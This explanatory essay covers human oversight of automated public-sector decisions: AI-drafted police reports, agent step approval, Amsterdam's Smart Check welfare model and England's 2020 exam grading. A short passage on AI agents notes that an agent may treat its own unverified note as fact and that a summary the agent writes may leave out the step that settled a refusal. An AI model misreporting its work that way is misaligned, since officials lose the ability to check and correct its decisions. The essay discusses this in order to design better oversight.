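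These results don't show whether officers reviewed the drafts well. Officers may have saved no time because the drafts were poor, or because they checked them as carefully as they should. Large time savings could have meant that they had stopped reading the drafts. To find out, researchers would need to compare finished reports with the video and count errors and omissions in both AI-drafted and ordinary reports, since officers also make mistakes without AI.

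Axon's simpler product, Form One, fills in details such as names and addresses. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, tested it for seven months. In emails that Forbes obtained and Techdirt quotes, officers complained that it got names and number plates wrong even when they were stated clearly in the footage. One wrote that a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes. Axon said Lafayette had early access and implied that the final version would be better. This was a narrow task with known answers, so officers could see and correct the errors, but doing so took longer than filling in the form themselves.

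Some prosecutors are wary of AI-written reports. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, refuses any police narrative written with AI's help, although EFF quotes a memo in which the office hopes such reports will become reliable. In Michigan, where a small but growing number of departments use these tools, Wayne County's prosecutor has urged caution, according to KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026).

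### The dispute over the first draft

When EFF investigated Draft One, the software did not keep its original draft after an officer exported the report. EFF objects that nobody can then tell which words came from the software and which from the officer. If an officer generates several drafts, nobody can compare them for different interpretations of the recording. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* describes an audit trail that shows when someone has used the tool, but EFF found that the examples it obtained showed little about how officers used it.

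Axon told Ars Technica, for the article *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, that it designed Draft One to mirror existing practice, in which police keep only the final, approved report. It also said that officers must edit, review and approve every report and remain fully responsible for it.

The comparison with existing practice is weaker than it looks, because an officer's rough draft and final report both come from her own memory, whereas an AI draft is a separate account that may influence what she remembers. If a report states that a man threatened her, it matters at trial whether she remembered the threat or accepted the software's reading of a muffled recording. A department that keeps the drafts could also track which errors its officers catch.

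Keeping drafts may also discourage officers from making changes if they expect defence lawyers to study each one, much as Poland's clerks avoided corrections that the ministry might check. Courts could reduce this pressure by holding officers as responsible for the sentences they leave alone as for those they change.

Since January 2026, California has required police who use AI to write a report to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report. The report must disclose that AI helped to write it, and the officer must sign a statement that she reviewed it and that the facts are true. Utah's 2025 law also requires a disclaimer and has the officer certify that she checked the report for accuracy, but it does not require police to keep the draft. In Utah, her signature may therefore be the only evidence of review, and she could sign without reading the report.

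### Agents that carry out many steps

An AI agent plans a task, uses other software to carry it out, and chooses each step based on the last. An agent handling the tenant's claim might search her records, write to her landlord, update her file, calculate the benefit and send the decision.

Asking a person to approve every step soon becomes unworkable. If each claim takes 40 steps and the office handles 200 claims a day, the 8,000 approvals would take about 67 hours at 30 seconds each. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, will complete only 67% of claims (0.99⁴⁰) without an error. Reviewers who caught 80% of the errors at each step would raise that to 92%. If they caught only 10% because they were clicking through a thousand approvals a day, it would rise to 70%.

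Each of an agent's steps can also look harmless on its own. Searching an address is routine, and so is noting on a file that a second adult lives there. Twenty steps later, the agent may treat its own note as an established fact and refuse the claim. The official who approves the refusal letter may not realise that this information came from the agent's note.

The alternative is to limit what the agent can do and save human approval for a few important steps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates an agent's authority into the data it may read, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. The framework applies these limits when the agent acts. It also includes budgets, breakers that stop the agent, and a record that links each action to the data behind it.

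The housing office could let an agent read files and draft letters freely, but require an official's approval before it contacts a landlord or stops a payment. Approval is most valuable before a step that would do great harm and be hard to reverse. An automatic cutoff might also halt the agent if it proposed more than 20 refusals in an hour. The people who set these limits would then do most of the oversight, but the official who approves a refusal would still have to judge the agent's analysis.

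It is hard to tell how far public bodies have adopted agents. The ICO lists government as a potential user but describes many uses as unproven or still in development. Doctronic's prescription service in Utah is close to being an agent, and doctors there review the whole renewal instead of each step.

The UK regulator, the ICO, is still working out how the rules on automated decisions apply to AI agents. Its *Data protection and privacy risks* warns that agents may work at a speed or complexity that people find hard to understand. The ICO ran a call for evidence from 8 October to 20 November 2026. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 requests under six themes. The ICO asks how logs can support lawful decisions made in several stages, and how organisations can make tampering with those logs obvious. It also asks about summaries that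 show what an agent did and whose data it used.

The call does not bind anyone, but Rijo reports that the answers will inform the planned statutory code. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes the ICO's Richard Nevinson as saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance".

The British test of meaningful human involvement is hard to apply to decisions made in stages. In the tenant's case, the agent's note about a second adult may settle the outcome long before an official sees the letter. The note might be missing from a summary of the agent's work, especially if the agent writes the summary. It would be safer for ordinary software to log every search, message and change to the file. Nobody could read the whole log at 8,000 steps a day, but an official could check each fact the agent added about a tenant before using it to refuse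 her claim.

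## Approving a system before use and appealing against its results

Agencies and councils can stop a bad system before it affects anyone, and residents can challenge its results afterwards. An official who checks every fact an AI agent adds to a tenant's file may protect that tenant, but she doesn't choose whether the city uses the agent, and she may never hear that another tenant won an appeal over the same mistake.

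### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. He found three approaches:

- Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does.
- Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. Ten of these concern American risk scores used in criminal justice or in Allegheny County's child-protection service.
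- Seven ask for "meaningful" human input. One is a Washington State law on facial recognition.

Green objects that people mostly can't do what these policies require. Limits on solely automated decisions don't cover most high-stakes systems, because an official already has the final say, and an agency can avoid the limits by having an official sign off as a formality. Officials with real discretion often override the software's good advice and follow its bad advice. The policies that require meaningful input don't define it, and the aids they recommend, such as explanations of the software's output, have often not helped in experiments.

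Green also objects that promising human review makes it easier to adopt bad software and to blame junior staff when it fails. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in a risk score, but let judges consider it in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, since a score that can't change a sentence is useless. A judge could treat the score as one factor among several, but the court gave little evidence that judges can weigh it well.

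Detroit's police chief blamed the investigation for the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, saying that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed." Green replies that the chief and the suppliers chose to use software that, by the chief's own account, was wrong 96% of the time.

His claim about people's abilities now looks too broad. Many of the experiments he cites gave people no information that the software lacked. Child-protection staff in Allegheny County and Colorado had extra information and did better, although the Colorado results appeared after his article. His objection about adoption and blame is stronger, because an agency can satisfy most of these policies without showing that its reviewers help.

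### Evidence first, then a vote

Green wants agencies to justify a high-stakes system in writing before they use it. He would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition. For the rest, an agency would ask how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is. If the decision needs little discretion and the software is trustworthy, the software can mostly decide. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the software is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency should add software only if research shows it improves their decisions.

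An agency that plans to rely on reviewers would also have to test them with the software, first in laboratory experiments with members of the public and then with its own staff. It would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the system. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. None of the policies he surveyed required testing people and software together before use.

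*How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) similarly argues that American state leaders often decide how to use AI without first asking whether they should.

Testing and approval take time, and delay can do harm if the software works. In the Colorado trial, there were about 4 fewer hospital admissions for injuries per 100 children when staff could see a risk score. If that uncertain estimate is right, a county that delayed the score for 1,000 such children would have about 40 more admissions. A useful tool could also fail a laboratory test. The Colorado teams combined the score with what they knew about a new allegation, which a volunteer at a computer could not do. Approving a small randomised trial would reduce both problems more than requiring full proof beforehand.

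Councillors may also lack the expertise to judge a technical report. Rotterdam has had an Algoritmeadviesraad, an advisory council of academic experts on algorithms, since 2022. But some important questions need no mathematics. Rotterdam once used a welfare-fraud algorithm that journalists found was biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city could have found such biases before using the algorithm by examining its categories. That is easier to say in hindsight, but a councillor can ask why being a parent should count as a sign of fraud.

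An approval rule also has to be enforced. Boston police have needed the city council's permission for surveillance technology since 2021, but they have repeatedly acquired and used it without permission, according to *Councillors to push for tougher rule on police use of surveillance tech* (Miller, 2026). All but one of the councillors have signed on to an amendment meant to stop this.

### The safeguards in Amsterdam's Smart Check

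Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to build a fair system. When someone there applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application needs investigating. Investigators can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced, and in more than half of cases they find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a system called Smart Check to decide which applications to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more of the faulty applications and save €2.4 million a year.

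Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, describes the safeguards for Amsterdam's welfare model. The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and past benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model whose scores people can trace back to those facts. It also tested the model for bias and consulted its data protection officer, a city privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte, all of whom approved.

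There were also several human checks. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged application really needed investigating, another would investigate it, and a third would decide. Staff also received instructions and training on automation bias.

In March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and their advocates, called on the city to stop the project, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council also objected to the use of age and to the lack of democratic control. The city removed age and some other variables but carried on, since the council could only advise.

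### Bias before and during the pilot

The city first ran the model on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for people with and without Dutch nationality:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
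| Share it flagged among people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the last, since flags against them were more likely to be mistaken. When the true rate of faulty applications differs between groups, reducing the gap on one measure can widen it on another, so a city has to choose which kind of unfairness matters most. Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row, so that no group would bear more than its share of needless investigations.

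By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely as those with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals. The city then changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases during training. This removed most of the nationality gap but widened one between full-time parents and other applicants. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

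In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the other direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch nationals more likely than others. The journalists also found that the model led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding faulty applications. The city's research platform reports more favourably that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

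The extra investigations may have occurred because more than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports suggests that a higher threshold would have prevented the extra investigations, but not the new bias.

The pilot may also have been too small to show whether the model was biased. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, a rate 22% higher for women. With 800 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce that difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the city would have needed about 6,400 applications, or at least a year at the pilot's pace. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months.

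Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The work had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### What a council vote could have changed

The city compared groups and found that women were wrongly flagged more often than men, and an official with the power to stop the system acted on the finding. None of the three employees who handled an application could have seen this pattern from a single file, which supports Green's view that reviewing individual cases is not enough.

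The Smart Check case gives less support to the idea that a vote beforehand would have been enough. The city told its council about the system only in March 2023, the month it had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party councillor, complained that the council was "being informed" rather than asked. But if councillors had voted then, they might well have approved the model, because it appeared both fairer and more accurate than the caseworkers.

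A council would do better to approve a system for a limited period and decide in advance what would require stopping it. For example, it could let the system process 6,400 applications and require the city to stop using it if any group's rate of wrong flags was more than a fifth above another's. Councillors could debate what counts as fair before anyone had an interest in defending the results.

Amsterdam also applied a stricter standard to the software than to its staff. When the pilot ended, the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. It promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times. Councils that ask for evidence about new software should also ask for the same evidence about the staff the software would replace.

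Amsterdam's city council has since abolished the Participation Council. In its decision, *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), the city council said that the arrangement was not working properly and that it would prepare a new one. The decision does not mention Smart Check.

Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised Amsterdam against Smart Check, asked why the city didn't build software to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Amsterdam has since moved a little closer to that. According to Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*, since July 2025 software has picked out applications that qualify for tax relief, and staff make the final decision. If the software misses someone, staff can still approve the application, and nobody is investigated because of a wrong score.

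### Registers, ordinances and the UN toolbox

City rules on AI differ greatly in what they require:

| Instrument | What it requires | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Helsinki's disclosure guidance, October 2026 | Tell people when AI affects their service or case | City services |
| Somerville's draft ordinance, November 2026 | No AI-written police reports or automated housing decisions | Nobody until it passes |
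| UN toolbox, November 2026 | Nothing binding | Nobody |

MoveTheNeedle.news' *UN smart city AI toolbox puts people in charge of public decisions* (2026) reports that Helsinki also has a public register that lists AI systems, their purposes and the officials who supervise them. Current entries include a parking chatbot and a library assistant. Residents can use the register to find out whom to ask, but it doesn't give them a new decision or a vote on the system.

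Registers also need updating. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check lists the system as out of use but still states that the model treats groups more equally than staff do. The entry leaves out the pilot's results, so a resident who read it would not learn why the city stopped using the system.

Somerville, a city next to Cambridge, is considering outright bans. Cortez (2026), in *Somerville AI Oversight Ordinance Targets City Hall Use*, reports that councillors introduced the draft ordinance in November. A ban is easier to check than a requirement for meaningful review, because nobody has to judge how carefully an official read a file. But it rules out uses that might help, and its effect depends on how "automated" is defined. If a housing decision no longer counted as automated once an official had quickly confirmed it, the city could avoid the ban in the same way that agencies avoid limits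 on solely automated decisions.

Two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UN-Habitat, launched their toolbox for cities on 4 November in Barcelona. It recommends light safeguards for routine drafting. For housing or welfare, it recommends much stricter ones, such as human rights assessments, independent reviews and consultation with the people affected. It also advises cities to make sure complaints reach someone with the authority to act.

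The advice on complaints addresses errors like one that journalists at The Markup reported in 2024. They found that New York City's chatbot for businesses was wrongly telling owners they could keep their workers' tips. The city pointed to its disclaimers, but owners who need the chatbot to explain the rules are unlikely to spot such a mistake.

### England's 2020 exam grades

In 2020 England cancelled its school exams because of the pandemic. Teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. The exams regulator, Ofqual, then used a statistical model to set the final grades. For larger classes, the model predicted how many pupils at a school would get each grade, based on the school's recent results and on how well its current pupils had done in earlier exams. Pupils then received those grades in the order their teachers had ranked them.

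If the model predicted that the best grade in a physics class would be a B, the top pupil got a B, even if her teacher was sure she would have earned an A*. Pupils in very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which tended to be higher. This helped private schools, where small classes are more common.

When A-level results came out on 13 August, about 39% of grades, roughly 280,000, were lower than the teachers' estimates. Schools could appeal if someone had used the wrong data, or if their past results were a poor guide to that year's pupils. But a pupil could not appeal simply because she was better than her school's record suggested. Her data were right and the model had worked as Ofqual intended, so there was no error to correct on appeal.

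Ji (2026) points out in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that recourse usually begins after someone has set the target. In 2020 a school could dispute the numbers that went into the model, but not whether a pupil's grade should depend on earlier pupils' results.

A wider right of appeal would have been too slow. If each lowered grade took an hour to review, 1,000 reviewers working full time would have needed seven weeks, and universities were filling their places within days. On 17 August, after protests, the government and Ofqual gave pupils their teachers' grades unless the model's were higher. This corrected the systematic error all at once but inflated grades, with the share of A-levels graded A or A* rising from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%.

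Ofqual had consulted the public on its approach that spring, but this did not prevent the failure. Most people could not have told from a description of the method how it would affect a particular pupil. Publishing examples of pupils it would treat badly, such as an outstanding one at a weak school, might have started the public debate before results day.

### Who appeals, and how often they win

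No one has a general count of appeals against automated decisions, but figures from particular services suggest that few people appeal and that many appeals succeed. KFF, an American health-policy research group, found that patients and doctors appealed against 11.7% of private Medicare insurers' refusals to approve treatment in advance in 2023. The insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals that were appealed. The figures don't separate refusals that involved software from the rest. The re-marks of Texas school tests followed a similar pattern, although a smaller share succeeded.

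A high success rate on appeal does not show how many of the original decisions were wrong. In the Medicare figures, people appealed about 117 of every 1,000 refusals and won about 96 of those appeals. If none of the other 883 refusals deserved reversal, about 10% of all refusals were wrong. If they deserved reversal half as often as the appealed ones were reversed, about 46% were wrong. Some reversals happen because a doctor sends in a missing document, so the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available.

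People with the least money and time are probably the least likely to appeal, as the Dallas principal expected of his pupils' parents. Green argues that a right to human review puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) says that widespread secrecy about risk profiling leaves people powerless to challenge it.

A city can make appeals more useful by checking, whenever an appeal succeeds, whether other people have the same problem. If the housing-benefit tenant proves that the man at her address is her brother, officials could search for every refusal based on a shared address and reopen those that might involve relatives, which would help tenants who never appealed. Under Robodebt, by contrast, Australia's government lost individual cases and carried on as before.

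### What makes a human intervention seem fair

In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied how people affected by automated decisions see human involvement in them. They interviewed 21 people who let their homes to holidaymakers, then ran an experiment in which 223 people read about a city looking for illegal holiday lets. The researchers varied whether software decided alone or together with a person, whether the software followed fixed rules or estimated probabilities, and whether its data were public.

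Participants rated the person and software together as more capable and better-intentioned than software alone. They also seemed to rate the pair higher on integrity, although the researchers had not planned that analysis. Those who saw the decision-maker as capable and principled tended to find the process fairer. The type of software and the source of its data had no clear effect of their own on perceived integrity.

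Earlier experiments on whether human involvement makes automated decisions seem fairer had mixed results. Yurrita and colleagues cite two that found no significant difference in perceived fairness between software alone and software with a human supervisor. In one, the supervisor checked every decision, and in the other, only the low-confidence ones. A third, by Nagtegaal, found that involving a person could make simple decisions seem fairer when the person weighed the software's advice before deciding. People may care whether a person makes the decision or only supervises it, but the experiments differed in too many ways to be sure. Explanations have more consistently made people feel better informed, and people who feel better informed tend to see the process as fairer.

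These ratings measure how a process looks to people, and a nominal review can look good. A refusal letter stating that "an official has reviewed your case" may reassure a tenant even if the official spent ten seconds on the case. The letter would be more useful if it named the official and listed the documents the official had read. The tenant could then see that the official had not read her note about her brother, and say so in her appeal.
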